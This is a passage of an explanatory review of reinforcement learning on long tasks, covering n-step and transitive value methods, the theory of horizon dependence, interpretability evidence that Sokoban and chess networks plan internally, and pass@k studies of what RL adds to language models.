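Park and colleagues compared two versions of DQN (deep Q-network), which is Q-learning with a neural network. One used ordinary one-step targets, and the other used 64-step returns. With 4,096 states, the 64-step returns shortened the chain of estimates from 4,095 to about 64.

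As the lock grew longer, one-step DQN's success rate fell faster than 64-step DQN's. The two had similar training errors, but the one-step version's value estimates were much further from the true values, and their errors grew with distance from the goal. Larger networks and slower updates made little difference. Park and colleagues concede that a much larger network with a very low learning rate might still succeed.

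In the recordings that suited the 64-step version, half of the segments contained 64 correct actions in a row, which random choices would produce about once in 18 billion billion attempts. One-step DQN did even worse on those recordings, so the data don't explain its deficit. The lock is good evidence that length harms one-step temporal-difference learning even when exploration is no longer a problem, but it doesn't show that length harms every RL method.

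### Why a distant goal is hard for the policy

Even with exact values, the policy would still have a difficult function to learn. A robot can often reach a nearby goal by heading straight towards it, but the correct first move towards a distant goal can depend on the layout of the whole building. For example, two goals on opposite sides of a long wall may be only a metre apart, yet a robot 100 m away may have to turn left for one and right for the other.

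A two-level policy splits this work between its levels. Park and colleagues did not test this effect separately on a simple task, so their evidence comes from comparing methods on the four large tasks.

### Looking several steps ahead in the data

An n-step return, which the 64-step version of DQN uses, replaces the one-step target with

rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₜ₊ₙ₋₁ + γⁿ V(sₜ₊ₙ)

The rewards come from the recording, and only the last term is an estimate. With n = 50, information about a goal 1,000 steps away passes through about 20 estimates. But the value assigned to the first action then also depends on what the recorded agent did next. If a robot took the correct turn and then wandered for 49 steps, the turn gets a low value.

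Park and colleagues combined n-step returns with a two-level policy in a method called SHARSA, short for state, high-level action, reward, state, high-level action:

1. Two networks learn by imitation. Given the final goal, the upper one proposes a state that a recorded agent might reach n steps later. Given that state as a subgoal, the lower one proposes the next action.
2. A value network learns from n-step returns how useful each subgoal is for reaching the final goal, assuming that the agent then continues as the recorded agents did.
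3. When the agent acts, the upper network proposes 32 subgoals and the program picks the one with the highest value. The lower network then chooses an action towards it.

Double SHARSA also picks the lower network's action from several proposals. The table gives success rates at the end of training on a billion steps of data.

| Method | Eight cubes | 20 buttons | 24 buttons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flow BC | 0% | 0% | 0% |
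| Flow BC with two levels | 27% | 5% | 4% |
| SAC+BC | 0% | 16% | 16% |
| SAC+BC with n-step returns | 0% | 71% | 36% |
| HIQL (two levels, one-step values) | 22% | 10% | 10% |
| SHARSA | 21% | 96% | 71% |
| Double SHARSA | 16% | 98% | 72% |

The n-step returns helped on the puzzles but not on the cubes. They also helped in the maze, where, a fifth of the way through training, SAC+BC reached 82 per cent with them and 5 per cent without. As in Nachum and colleagues' experiments, a single-level agent gained a great deal from multi-step returns alone.

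By contrast, splitting the policy clearly helped on the cubes but did little on the puzzles. SHARSA did well on the puzzles, but on the cubes it was no better than two-level imitation, so its learned values added nothing there. Its success rate on the cubes even fell from 36 to 21 per cent when the data grew from 100 million to a billion steps.

Park and colleagues acknowledge that no method mastered all four tasks. They also say that using two levels reduces the build-up of errors but does not eliminate it, because a long enough task still needs a long chain of estimates. Their n-step methods assume that the recorded behaviour is nearly optimal over short stretches, although double SHARSA relaxes this assumption somewhat.

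### When short segments hide the right choice

*Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Nidadala and Guthi, 2026) argues that shortening the horizon can make good and bad policies indistinguishable, even with unlimited data. In its simplest example, an agent chooses L or R once and then moves along a corridor with no further choices. At the end it receives a reward of 1 if it chose L and 0 if it chose R.

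Suppose the corridor has four positions and the learning program receives only three-step segments that begin at the first position, after the choice. Every segment then contains the same four positions and three rewards of zero. The reward for the choice comes one step later, so no program can work out from these segments that L is better.

The argument is correct only for segments that contain neither the choice, nor the reward, nor any trace of which choice the agent made. Park and colleagues' n-step returns add a learned value at the end of each segment. If the state records the choice, the fourth position after L gets a value of 1, since the next step gives a reward of 1. The end-of-segment values then carry this back to earlier positions, and after one or two more updates, L has a value of 1 at the start and R has a value of 0.

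If the state does not record the choice, the agent only partly observes its situation. One-step learning without memory would then also fail, so the short segments are not the only cause.

In another of Nidadala and Guthi's examples, greedy actions bring an immediate reward and a later penalty. Suppose a greedy agent earns 1 for each of four steps and then loses 10, while a patient agent gets 0. A program that scores only the first four steps chooses the greedy actions, which total 4 over those steps but −6 overall. A learned value at the end of the segment can also correct this, if the state records the earlier greedy actions.

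Their warning therefore applies mainly to methods that ignore everything beyond the segment. For n-step returns, poor behaviour within the recorded segments is probably the more serious problem.

### Why more steps need not require more data

In 2018, Jiang and Agarwal conjectured that the amount of data needed to learn a task must grow at least as some power of the number of steps. In *Is Long Horizon Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Short Horizon Reinforcement Learning?* (2020), Wang and colleagues disproved this for tasks small enough to store in a table. If the total reward in an episode is at most 1, the number of samples needs to grow only with the logarithm of the episode's length, and going from 100 to 10,000 steps only doubles that logarithm.

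*Horizon-Free Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (2022) also credits a 2021 paper by Zhang and colleagues with logarithmic growth, in this case of the total reward lost during learning. Li, Wang and Yang (2021), in *Settling the Horizon-Dependence of Sample Complexity in Reinforcement Learning*, removed even the logarithmic dependence. With fixed numbers of states and actions, the number of episodes their algorithm needs does not depend on episode length, although longer episodes still contain more steps.

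The limit on total reward makes the comparison fair. If every step could give a reward of 1, a 10,000-step task could have values up to 10,000, and coming within 0.1 of the best policy would be a much stricter requirement than on a ten-step task.

The result is less surprising for a building with 100 positions, where an episode of 10,000 steps can visit each position many times. The extra steps provide more data without adding anything new to learn. In the combination lock, by contrast, doubling the length doubles the number of correct actions to memorise. A robot's longer routes also usually pass through more places. The theory implies that longer duration need not make a task harder to learn, but this conclusion does not extend to larger size.

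The guarantees also do not carry over to deep networks, because they assume a table with a separate entry for every state. A network has to generalise from similar images, and its errors can pass from one estimate to the next even when there is plenty of data.

The algorithms also differ greatly from the ones that train robots. The algorithm in Wang and colleagues' proof evaluates every policy in a large set, which could take an impractical amount of computation even when it needs few samples. Park and colleagues mention Zhang and colleagues' work as a reason to think the long-horizon problem might be solvable, but leave open whether deep RL can use the same principle.

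### How far ahead an agent has to search

Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, looked for a measure of difficulty that predicts when deep RL works. Their "effective horizon" has nothing to do with the discount factor. It measures roughly how many steps ahead an agent has to search through every possibility before it can evaluate the rest by acting at random. They define it with a simple algorithm:

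1. Try every sequence of k actions from the current step.
2. After each sequence, act at random until the episode ends. Do this m times and average the returns.
3. Keep the first action of the best sequence, then repeat the procedure from the next step.

With A possible actions and T steps in an episode, this takes T²Aᵏm steps of experience. The effective horizon H is the smallest value of k + log_A m for which k and m find an optimal policy at least half the time. With those values of k and m, the total is T²Aᴴ steps.

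In the corridor with 20 junctions and 20-step episodes, the agent earns the reward only if it makes 20 correct choices in a row. The effective horizon is about 20, and the algorithm needs roughly 420 million steps.

Suppose instead that the robot receives a reward at the end equal to the number of correct choices it made before its first mistake. A correct first choice always gives a reward of at least 1, while a wrong one gives 0, so one random trial of each is enough to tell them apart. The effective horizon is 1, and the algorithm needs only 800 steps. Episode length and reward delay are the same in both versions, so neither explains why the first is so much harder.

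Laidlaw and colleagues calculated the effective horizon for 155 tasks from video games and grid worlds, each lasting 10 to 200 steps. In about two thirds of them, an agent could act optimally by taking the action that would give the highest return if all later actions were random. PPO solved 77 per cent of these tasks within 5 million steps, compared with 29 per cent of the others.

The table compares how well two formulas predicted the results. The worst-case formula uses the full episode length. For each algorithm, the correlations are based on how the tasks it solved rank by the amount of experience it needed.

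| Prediction based on | Correlation, PPO | Correlation, DQN | Correct about whether PPO would succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full length, worst case | 0.24 | 0.15 | 63% |
| Effective horizon | 0.81 | 0.74 | 86% |

Always predicting success would have been right for 61 per cent of the tasks, so the worst-case formula was almost useless for predicting success. The effective horizon was much better, although its estimate of how much experience PPO needed was typically wrong by a factor of about 31. It predicted the benefit of reward shaping less well, with correlations of 0.48 for PPO and 0.35 for DQN.

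In a navigation task with a reward only at the goal, a robot deep inside a pocket has to pass through the pocket's opening to reach the goal. Random trials that start nearer the opening succeed more often, so looking one step ahead (k = 1) can be enough to find the right direction. But in a large building, so few random trials reach the goal that the number needed, m, is very large, which makes the effective horizon long even with k = 1.

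All 155 tasks were deterministic and had a small set of possible actions. The calculation also needs a complete table of states and outcomes. *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (2023) extends the approach to tasks with random outcomes. Laidlaw and colleagues' original measure also leaves out generalisation, the ability to apply what worked in one place to a similar one. A robot that has learned to get round walls in many buildings may find a new building easier than that building's effective horizon suggests.

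### Joining two halves of a route

Another way to shorten the chain of estimates is to join whole segments of a route. If a robot gets a reward of 1 on reaching goal g, and the shortest route from s takes d steps, the value is γᵈ. Going through an intermediate point w cannot be shorter than the best route, so training can use the update

V(s, g) ← max over w of V(s, w) · V(w, g)

Combining two one-step segments gives the value of a two-step route, and combining two of those gives the value of a four-step route. At best, ten rounds of doubling cover 1,024 steps, while one-step updates take about 1,024 rounds.

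When a network estimates the values, taking the maximum tends to select shortcuts that don't exist, as in Eysenbach and colleagues' search over learned distances. With this update, the error also spreads to every longer route that uses such a shortcut. Versions of the update without a separate planner had mostly worked only in simple mazes and grids.

*Transitive RL* (Park, Oberai and colleagues, 2025) restricts the intermediate points to states that lay between s and g in the same recording, and replaces the strict maximum with a softer one. Joining segments combines their errors, so if the values of both halves are 5 per cent too high, their product is about 10 per cent too high. Training therefore gives more weight to short segments, whose values have to be accurate first. The method outperformed earlier offline goal-conditioned methods on long robot tasks, some of over 1,000 steps.

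Transitive RL assumes that an action always has the same result. *GTRL* (Chowdhury, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) shows the error that arises when this is false, using a teleporter that sends an agent to A or B with equal probability. The goal is one step from A and ten steps from B. With γ = 0.99, the true value at the teleporter is 0.938, but joining recorded segments gives 0.980, as if the agent could always choose A. More data would not correct this, because the update uses the shortest recorded route without accounting for how likely it was.

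The restriction to a single recording also has a drawback. If one recording goes from the entrance to the stairs and another from the stairs to the roof, the method never trains a value for going from the entrance to the roof.

Chowdhury and colleagues fix both problems by bringing back one-step temporal-difference learning. A one-step target averages over the possible outcomes of an action and does not need an intermediate point from the same recording. Their method uses these targets for every pair of state and goal, and still joins segments where it can. Taking goals from later in a recording favours the outcome that happened to occur, so they also correct for that bias. On 19 benchmark tasks, their method had the highest average success rate of those they compared. This supports a narrower criticism of temporal-difference learning, that the one-step update works well over a single step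 but becomes unreliable when hundreds of estimates depend on one another.

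## Whether networks trained without a planner learn to plan

The remedies for long tasks discussed so far improve the values an agent learns in training. A planner instead works out a route when the agent needs one. A neural network also does computation between receiving an observation and choosing an action, and training by reward might teach it to use that computation to look for a route. If so, critics would be right that long tasks need planning but wrong that a separate program has to do it.

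Most of the evidence comes from puzzles and chess. Local minima come up only twice, once as a local optimum in training and once as a local minimum in space.

### What would count as planning

A robot that turns left at a wall and gets round it may have compared the routes round both ends. It may instead have learned many good reactions in training, including turning left at walls like this one. Its behaviour would look the same in both cases.

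Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, therefore look inside the network. ("Model-free" means that the agent has no separate model for predicting what its actions lead to.) They say an agent plans if it meets three conditions:

- it forms plans, meaning sequences of possible future actions;
- it evaluates them by predicting their consequences;
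- the plans influence what it does.

Researchers can test the last condition by changing the plan inside the network and checking whether the agent follows the new one. If the robot at the wall had only stored reactions, it would have no internal route to change.

In an earlier study, *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) judged whether an agent plans by its behaviour alone. They argued that a definition based on inner workings might exclude a network that copies a planner almost perfectly. They looked for an agent that copes with new situations, learns from little data and does better with more time to compute.

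### A puzzle agent that benefits from thinking time

Guez and colleagues worked mainly with Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on a small grid. The player cannot pull boxes, so a box in the wrong corner makes the level impossible to solve. The agent sees the whole board. It receives a reward of 10 for solving the level, 1 for each box it puts on a target, and a small penalty at every step.

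Guez and colleagues used an actor-critic method to train a network called DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM) and gave it no search program. A ConvLSTM is an LSTM that keeps a separate memory for every square of the board and updates it from the neighbouring squares. The main version of DRC has three ConvLSTM layers and runs through them three times before each move. After a billion training steps, the researchers compared it with other networks, including three with some form of planning built in.

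| Network | Built-in planning structure | New levels solved |
|---|---|---|
| DRC | None | 99% |
| ResNet (a deep image network) | None | 96% |
| Plain convolutional network | None | 92% |
| I2A | Simulates possible futures | 84% |
| Plain LSTM | None | 74% |
| ATreeC | Shaped like a search tree | 57% |
| VIN | Imitates dynamic programming | 56% |

The comparison may be somewhat unfair to the rivals, since the original I2A paper reported 90 per cent under different training conditions. But the networks with built-in planning had no advantage here.

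Four boxes and four targets can be arranged on an 8 by 8 area in about 400 billion ways, even without counting walls, so the network cannot have stored an answer for every board. It could still have learned reactions that work on many boards. The ResNet reached 96 per cent without any memory to carry a plan from one move to the next, which is a reason for caution about concluding that the network plans.

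The effect of thinking time is more specific evidence of planning, because a fixed reaction to the board would not improve with waiting. When Guez and colleagues made the DRC agent wait for up to ten steps at the start of each level, with the board unchanged, it solved about 5 per cent more of the medium-difficulty levels. A plain LSTM did not improve. DRC also lost only 3.5 per cent of its performance when it was trained with four boxes and tested with seven.

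Training still got stuck in some cases. Networks trained on only 1,000 different levels solved a smaller share of their own training levels than networks trained on more levels did. Guez and colleagues attribute this to exploration and mention local minima "in policy space", meaning local optima in training. A larger collection contains more easy levels, which an agent can learn from first.

### Reading moves 50 steps ahead

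In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained the same kind of network and used probes to look for its plans. These were simple classifiers like those Kobayashi and colleagues used to find subgoals in a network's internal numbers. One probe predicted, for each square, which way a box would next leave it, if at all. On difficult levels, it correctly predicted at least 90 per cent of box moves 50 steps ahead. A typical training level takes 30 steps to solve, so such a plan can cover a whole level.

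A probe can also find information that the network never uses. Taufeeque and colleagues therefore changed the network's activations so that the probe would read a different direction, and the box then moved in that direction 49.3 per cent of the time. Many of the failures were cases where the move would obviously have trapped the box and the network did not make it. The success rate was 82.5 per cent when a success in any of the three alternative directions counted. The same test with a probe for the agent's own movements succeeded only 20.7 per cent of the time.

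The probes also help explain why waiting is useful. With more thinking steps, the plans became longer and more accurate. The agent could solve some levels only after six thinking steps. When it started those levels without them, it pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early, which could block the other boxes.

The agent had even learned to gain planning time by sometimes walking in a small circle without touching a box, although every step reduced its reward. Most of these circles began in the first five steps, and the plan improved about 60 per cent faster during them than at comparable moments. Six forced thinking steps removed about three quarters of the early circles. When Taufeeque and colleagues retrained the agent with a smaller penalty for standing still than for moving, it replaced many of the circles with waiting. The circles would be unlikely to change in these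 ways if they were accidental habits.

### Changing the route in the agent's memory

Bush and colleagues ran a similar study at about the same time. Their agent trained on 8 by 8 boards for 250 million steps. For each square, one probe predicted the direction from which the agent would next enter it, and another predicted the direction in which a box would next leave it. Both probes looked ahead to the end of the episode, so the predictions for all squares together formed a plan for the rest of the level.

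The network stores 32 numbers g for each square in each layer. The probe has a list of 32 weights w for each possible answer, multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. The answer with the highest total wins. To make the network represent a particular answer, Bush and colleagues added the weights for that answer to the stored numbers:

g ← g + w

The experiment used levels with a short route and a slightly longer one, and the agent normally took the short route. The researchers then wrote "never" into the squares of the short route and a direction into the first square of the long one. They counted an intervention as successful only if the agent solved the level by the long route. As a control, they repeated the test with random weights of similar size.

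| Layer changed | Agent's route: probe / random | Box's route: probe / random |
|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6% / 33.7% | 56.2% / 31.5% |
| Second | 90.1% / 29.8% | 72.7% / 30.9% |
| Third | 98.8% / 27.8% | 80.6% / 4.1% |

In the examples Bush and colleagues show, altering the represented route changed the plan across the whole board, including its later parts and squares they had not touched. The intervention also changed the agent's actions. Bush and colleagues used simple handmade levels, 25 of each type in eight rotations and reflections, whereas Taufeeque and colleagues used standard difficult levels. Together, the two studies are strong evidence that these agents form plans and act on them.

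The evidence that the agents evaluate plans is weaker. Bush and colleagues show boards on which the agent first plans an impossible route and then replaces it with a longer one that works. But Taufeeque and colleagues could not find a number in the network that represented how good each plan was. The network's thinking time also did not correlate with the number of positions A* examined. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not generate several complete plans and choose the best one.

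### How the network builds a plan

A later study, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, suggests how the network can reject bad routes without scoring complete ones. It keeps several grids of numbers, called channels, each of which mostly corresponds to one direction of movement. A high number in a "right" channel means that a box on that square will go right. The network builds a route in four stages:

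1. It marks a few squares next to the boxes and targets.
2. It extends these marks square by square, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. It prefers straight lines and turns mainly when it cannot continue.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers, which spread back along a blocked path and erase its last few steps. Another path can then grow from there.
4. Where paths conflict, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.

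Searching from both ends is a standard planning technique, and the third stage is a form of backtracking. The network evaluates a route in the sense that it detects where the route is blocked, although it may never calculate a total value for it. Whether this meets Bush and colleagues' second condition depends on how much evaluation one requires.

Taufeeque and colleagues tested this account by erasing what the channels had stored from earlier steps. Erasing the 59 channels that hold paths cut the agent's success rate by 57.6 per cent, while erasing the other 37 cut it by 10.5 per cent. When they erased only 37 randomly chosen path channels, to match the size of the second group, the success rate still fell by 41.3 per cent. They also found the same kinds of channel and extension rule in four networks trained from different random seeds.

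This mechanism helps explain why the network needs thinking time. Each layer combines information from neighbouring squares, so nine passes can extend a path by roughly nine squares from either end. The network also uses a summary of the whole board, but it still needs several steps to develop a long path.

*Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (Anokhin, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2026) confirmed that agents benefit from continuing a calculation from one step to the next. It compared matched networks that either kept their memory between steps or started afresh each time, with about the same amount of calculation per step. Those with memory did better at every budget and needed only two to four layers for their best results. With the largest budget, networks without memory were still improving at 16 layers. Since the board is always fully visible, the benefit probably comes from continuing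 unfinished calculations rather than from remembering hidden objects, which is how recurrent memory helps a navigating robot.

Anokhin and colleagues also used Bush and colleagues' probes to compare a two-layer agent with a four-layer one. The four-layer agent had a more complete plan at first, but the two-layer agent caught up within a few steps and performed almost as well. The comparison again shows that plans develop over time, but it does not test whether the new agents depend on their plans.

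### Looking ahead in chess

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that combines a neural network with search. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the part of the network that proposes moves, with the search switched off. This part has 15 layers and chooses each move in a single pass, yet it has a rating of over 2,600 on the chess website Lichess.

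Jenner and colleagues selected about 22,500 puzzles that this network solved and a weaker version did not. They count each player's turn as one move, so the network makes the first and third moves. If the network looks ahead, it should represent the third move before choosing the first.

The researchers altered the board slightly, for example by adding a piece, and copied the network's internal numbers for one square from the altered board into its calculation for the original. Doing this at the square where the third move would end typically had an effect equivalent to lowering the probability of the correct first move from 50 to 13 per cent. For comparison, they did the same at the most influential other square in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the one where the first move ended. That effect was equivalent to a fall from 50 to about 37 per cent.

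A probe also identified the third move's destination square 92 per cent of the time, compared with 15 per cent in a network with random weights. This test covers only three moves of look-ahead, and Jenner and colleagues did not examine whether the network compares different lines of play. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, reports that the network can process information up to seven moves ahead and considers several lines, though how much it does so varies greatly with the position.

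A network can represent the right line and still not play it. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) found 8,648 puzzles in which the correct move was the network's first choice in a middle layer but not in its final output. The same tests as before showed that look-ahead was working in these positions. In 97 per cent of them, the network also estimated a higher chance of winning after the correct move than after the one it chose.

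Most of the correct moves were sacrifices, and the network usually played a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that it had learned a general preference for safe play. When they adjusted its internal numbers to counter that preference, it chose the correct move in 71.7 per cent of these puzzles. The network had a good plan and rated its result highly, but other learned habits determined the move. A robot's network could similarly represent a detour while the robot still drives straight towards the goal, so a failure to take the detour does not prove that the network never found it.

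### Which networks learned from a search program

The Sokoban agents learned from reward without any search program. Jenner and colleagues explain that the chess network instead learned by imitating the results of searches that an earlier Leela model had run while playing against itself. RL therefore produced the training data, but with the help of an explicit planner.

Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind built another well-known chess network, which is linked even more directly to search. Their paper, *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), treats chess as a planning problem that neither simple exhaustive search nor memorisation can solve. According to *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), the network approximates a strong search-based engine and plays at grandmaster level without searching. This shows that a network can compress much of what a planner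 does into a fixed calculation, but not that it could have learned to play so well without the planner's answers. Jenner and colleagues think the network may also look ahead internally, since its design and strength resemble Leela's, but they did not test this.

AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself, also trained its network on the results of search. The search tries out possible sequences of moves in a simulator that follows the exact rules. The network suggests which moves to try and estimates who is winning in the positions that follow. The search tries promising moves more often, and the network learns to match those frequencies. If 100 trials try three moves 70, 20 and 10 times, the network learns to give them probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Its better suggestions then improve the next search. MuZero, a later system, uses the same approach but learns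 its own model instead of receiving the rules. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* points out that this model does not have to predict what the agent will see.

### What explicit search still adds

MuZero can act with or without search after training, so the benefit of search during training can be measured separately from its benefit when the trained agent acts. *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020) found that in most of its test environments, search helped mainly by producing better learning targets for the network and more informative experience. Simple, shallow search often worked as well as more complex search. Searching when the trained agent acted helped greatly in only two environments, 9x9 Go and Acrobot, where the agent swings up a two-jointed pendulum.

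Search also improved MuZero's performance in unfamiliar situations only slightly, and only if the model was very accurate. One explanation, suggested in the study, is that many common test environments require little planning. Search helped more in Go, where the right move can depend on a long exchange.

The learned model also limits what search can do. *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023) removed the network's move suggestions from the search. Search with the learned model then failed completely in the games Lunar Lander and Breakout. In the simpler task of balancing a pole on a cart, it worked to some degree but did much worse than search with a correct model. The suggestions may keep the search away from situations that the model predicts badly, but an agent cannot rely on this in an unfamiliar situation.

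Sokoban shows more clearly that search can help at the time of action. On the hardest levels, Guez and colleagues' best network solved 80 per cent in under 48 minutes. A tree search guided by a smaller DRC network solved 94 per cent but took 10 hours. The search used the game's exact rules, so its predictions did not drift as a learned model's might. The levels were also ones that another DRC agent had failed ten times, which may have made them especially hard for such networks. Even so, the result suggests that learned planning produces good answers quickly and that explicit search can still find solutions it misses.

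### Very deep networks in a maze

More layers also let a network do more calculation before each action. Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025) tested this in *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, using contrastive RL, which had done best of the standard methods in Park and colleagues' offline maze. In the 2025 study, the agents collected their own experience and had to reach given goals without demonstrations or a distance reward. Their networks had between 4 and 1,024 layers, while most RL networks have two to five.

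In one maze, a simulated four-legged robot must first move away from the goal to get round a wall. Wang and colleagues plotted the values that two networks had learned. With 4 layers, the values largely followed straight-line distance and were high near the start, even though a wall blocked the direct way. The network's own estimates, not the designer's reward, produced this local minimum in space. With 64 layers, the high values followed the passage to the goal. The often-repeated contrast between heading straight for the goal and representing the maze therefore compares 4 layers with 64, not 1,000.

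The deeper networks also performed much better. In the long mazes for the four-legged robot, scores rose more than twentyfold as depth increased to 64 layers. A depth of 1,024 layers was tested only in a humanoid maze, where scores were still improving, but the network that chose the actions had 512 layers because a deeper one was unstable at the start of training.

In another test, the robot was trained only on goals up to 3 units away, then had to reach goals up to about 6 units away around a U-shaped wall. The 4-layer network reached only the easiest goal, 4 units away, while the 64-layer network sometimes reached the hardest. This means the 64-layer network could, to some extent, join short routes into a longer one without a search program.

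A further experiment separated learning ability from exploration by training deep and shallow networks on the same experience, which a third network had collected. The deep learner did much better than the shallow one when the collector was deep, but both did poorly when the collector was shallow. Temporal-difference methods gained nothing from more than 4 layers, and contrastive RL benefited little from depth when it learned from a fixed dataset.

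These results do not show planning in Bush and colleagues' sense, because Wang and colleagues did not look for future steps inside the network or change them. The robot may only have learned good values for the maze in which it had practised, which is enough for one known maze. In a new building, it would need values for a layout it had not seen, or a way to work out the route.

### From small boards to buildings

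Sokoban suits DRC unusually well. The network has a memory cell for every square, and each move affects only nearby squares, so a path on the board can become a path through the memory. A plain LSTM, which lacks this arrangement, solved fewer levels and gained nothing from thinking time. Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in a ResNet and in a small version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether a general-purpose agent can learn to plan in a general environment.

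The learned procedure also has a limited range. Taufeeque and colleagues adapted their network to larger boards by replacing the part that chooses the final action. It then solved long zigzag corridors on boards up to 15 by 15 squares but failed on boards of 16 by 16 or larger, however much computation time it had. In the later study, they increased the strength of the path-extending connections by a factor of 1.4, and the agent solved a 40 by 40 level. The network had learned a rule that could work over longer distances, but its original weights could not keep such long paths stable. A* has no comparable limit, given enough time and memory.

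Planning is similarly uneven in language models. Larger models plan more, but *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) reports that they do so through piecemeal abilities rather than a single mechanism.

The studies of Sokoban and chess do not show whether the recurrent navigation policies that reached goals 100 m away planned their routes. A robot in a building sees only part of its surroundings, and its movements do not always have the intended result. Fifty moves can cover a whole Sokoban level, while 50 decisions at five per second cover only ten seconds of driving.

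Researchers could use the same methods to help test this. They could train a probe to read the next few corridors from such a policy's memory, then change the represented route while leaving the camera image the same. If the robot took the corridor on the changed route and later returned to its original goal by a sensible route, that would be evidence of planning. The buildings would have to be new to the robot and contain loops, so that it had a choice of routes and could not succeed by following one wall.

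## What reinforcement learning adds to language models on long tasks

The Sokoban agents started with random moves and learned everything from reward. A language model, by contrast, has already learned to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) from a vast amount of text before RL begins, and it can already solve some problems. During RL, the model is the policy, the text so far is the state, and each new token is an action.

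The head start makes exploration much easier. In the corridor with 20 junctions, a random policy succeeds about once in a million attempts. A policy that chooses correctly 90 per cent of the time at each junction succeeds in 12 per cent of attempts, so the first batch already contains successes to reinforce. But the head start can also confine the search. If this policy instead chooses correctly only once in 10,000 times at one of the junctions, it completes the corridor about once in 74,000 attempts, and a whole training run may pass without a success.

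Critics say RL only makes a language model more likely to produce solutions it could already find, while supporters say RL can also teach it new ones. In this section, "local minimum" can only mean a local optimum in training, and none of the studies below showed that a model had reached one.

### Counting successes in k attempts

Researchers usually test the critics' claim with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each independent attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

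Suppose a test has 100 problems. Before RL, the model has a 5 per cent chance of solving each of 80 problems and no chance of solving the other 20. The table compares two possible results of training.

| Model | pass@1 | pass@10 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 4% | 32% | 80% |
| After RL: 50% chance on the same 80 problems | 40% | 80% | 80% |
| After RL: 60% chance on 70 problems, none on the rest | 42% | 70% | 70% |

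In the second row, RL has made the model ten times as likely to succeed on the first attempt, but pass@100 is unchanged because the model still cannot solve the other 20 problems. The model in the third row has the best pass@1 but can no longer solve ten problems that it could solve before.

### What Yue and colleagues found

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after RL with verifiable rewards, in which a program gives a reward of 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise. They tested Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion on six sets of mathematics problems, ranging from school exercises to competition problems. They also tested models on programming and on questions about images.

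The RL models did better than the original models with one attempt per problem, but the original models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. With 128 attempts per problem on the Minerva test set, the original 32-billion-parameter model solved about 9 per cent more of the problems than its RL version. Another RL model was nearly 30 per cent ahead with one attempt but also fell behind as the number of attempts increased.

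A model that makes hundreds of attempts may sometimes reach the right answer by a wrong argument, so Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest school problems that the models had solved. The original model and the RL model had each solved 25 of these. The original model gave at least one sound argument for 24 of them, and the RL model did so for 23. Lucky guesses do not explain the result, although the sample is small.

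Six RL algorithms gave similar results. Distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's solutions, did extend the range of problems the model could solve. As with Nachum and colleagues' single-level robots, the network could represent better behaviour than its own trials had produced.

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports a similar result for 29 school problems that a small Qwen model got wrong before RL and right afterwards. With its answers sampled at random, the original model solved 23.5 per cent of the problems in one attempt, 91 per cent within 16 attempts and all 29 within 64. The problems were easy, so this is weak evidence of what RL can add on hard ones.

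### Longer and more varied training

Yue and colleagues limited their conclusion to current methods and suggested training for longer and using tasks with many rounds of interaction. The 2026 survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* describes the opposing view that RL can find new solutions if the tasks are novel and training is long enough. ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning), a 2025 method, is based on this view.

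Some later experiments support it. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), models learned to write programs for unfamiliar puzzles and for simulations of bouncing balls. They made almost no progress for a long time, then improved abruptly, so the flat stretch was a plateau rather than a local optimum. In one case, performance later collapsed as training continued.

Harder problems may need a different remedy, because there is nothing to reinforce if every attempt fails. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues for controlling the order in which a model trains on easier and harder problems. A related idea is to give the model part of a worked solution. In a 20-step problem with the same odds as the corridor, a model that receives the first 15 steps succeeds once in 32 attempts instead of once in a million.

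*KARL* (2026) used RL to train the language model GLM 4.5 Air as an agent and tested it on knowledge tasks. After three rounds of RL, the agent's best score in two attempts exceeded the original model's best in sixteen. The paper treats this as evidence of new ability, but the same result could occur if RL only made the model more likely to find solutions it could already produce. For example, if RL raised the chance of success per attempt from 5 to 40 per cent, the trained agent would succeed at least once in two attempts 64 per cent of the time, compared with 56 per cent for the original model in sixteen attempts. The original model would still be able to solve the task, with a 99 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts.

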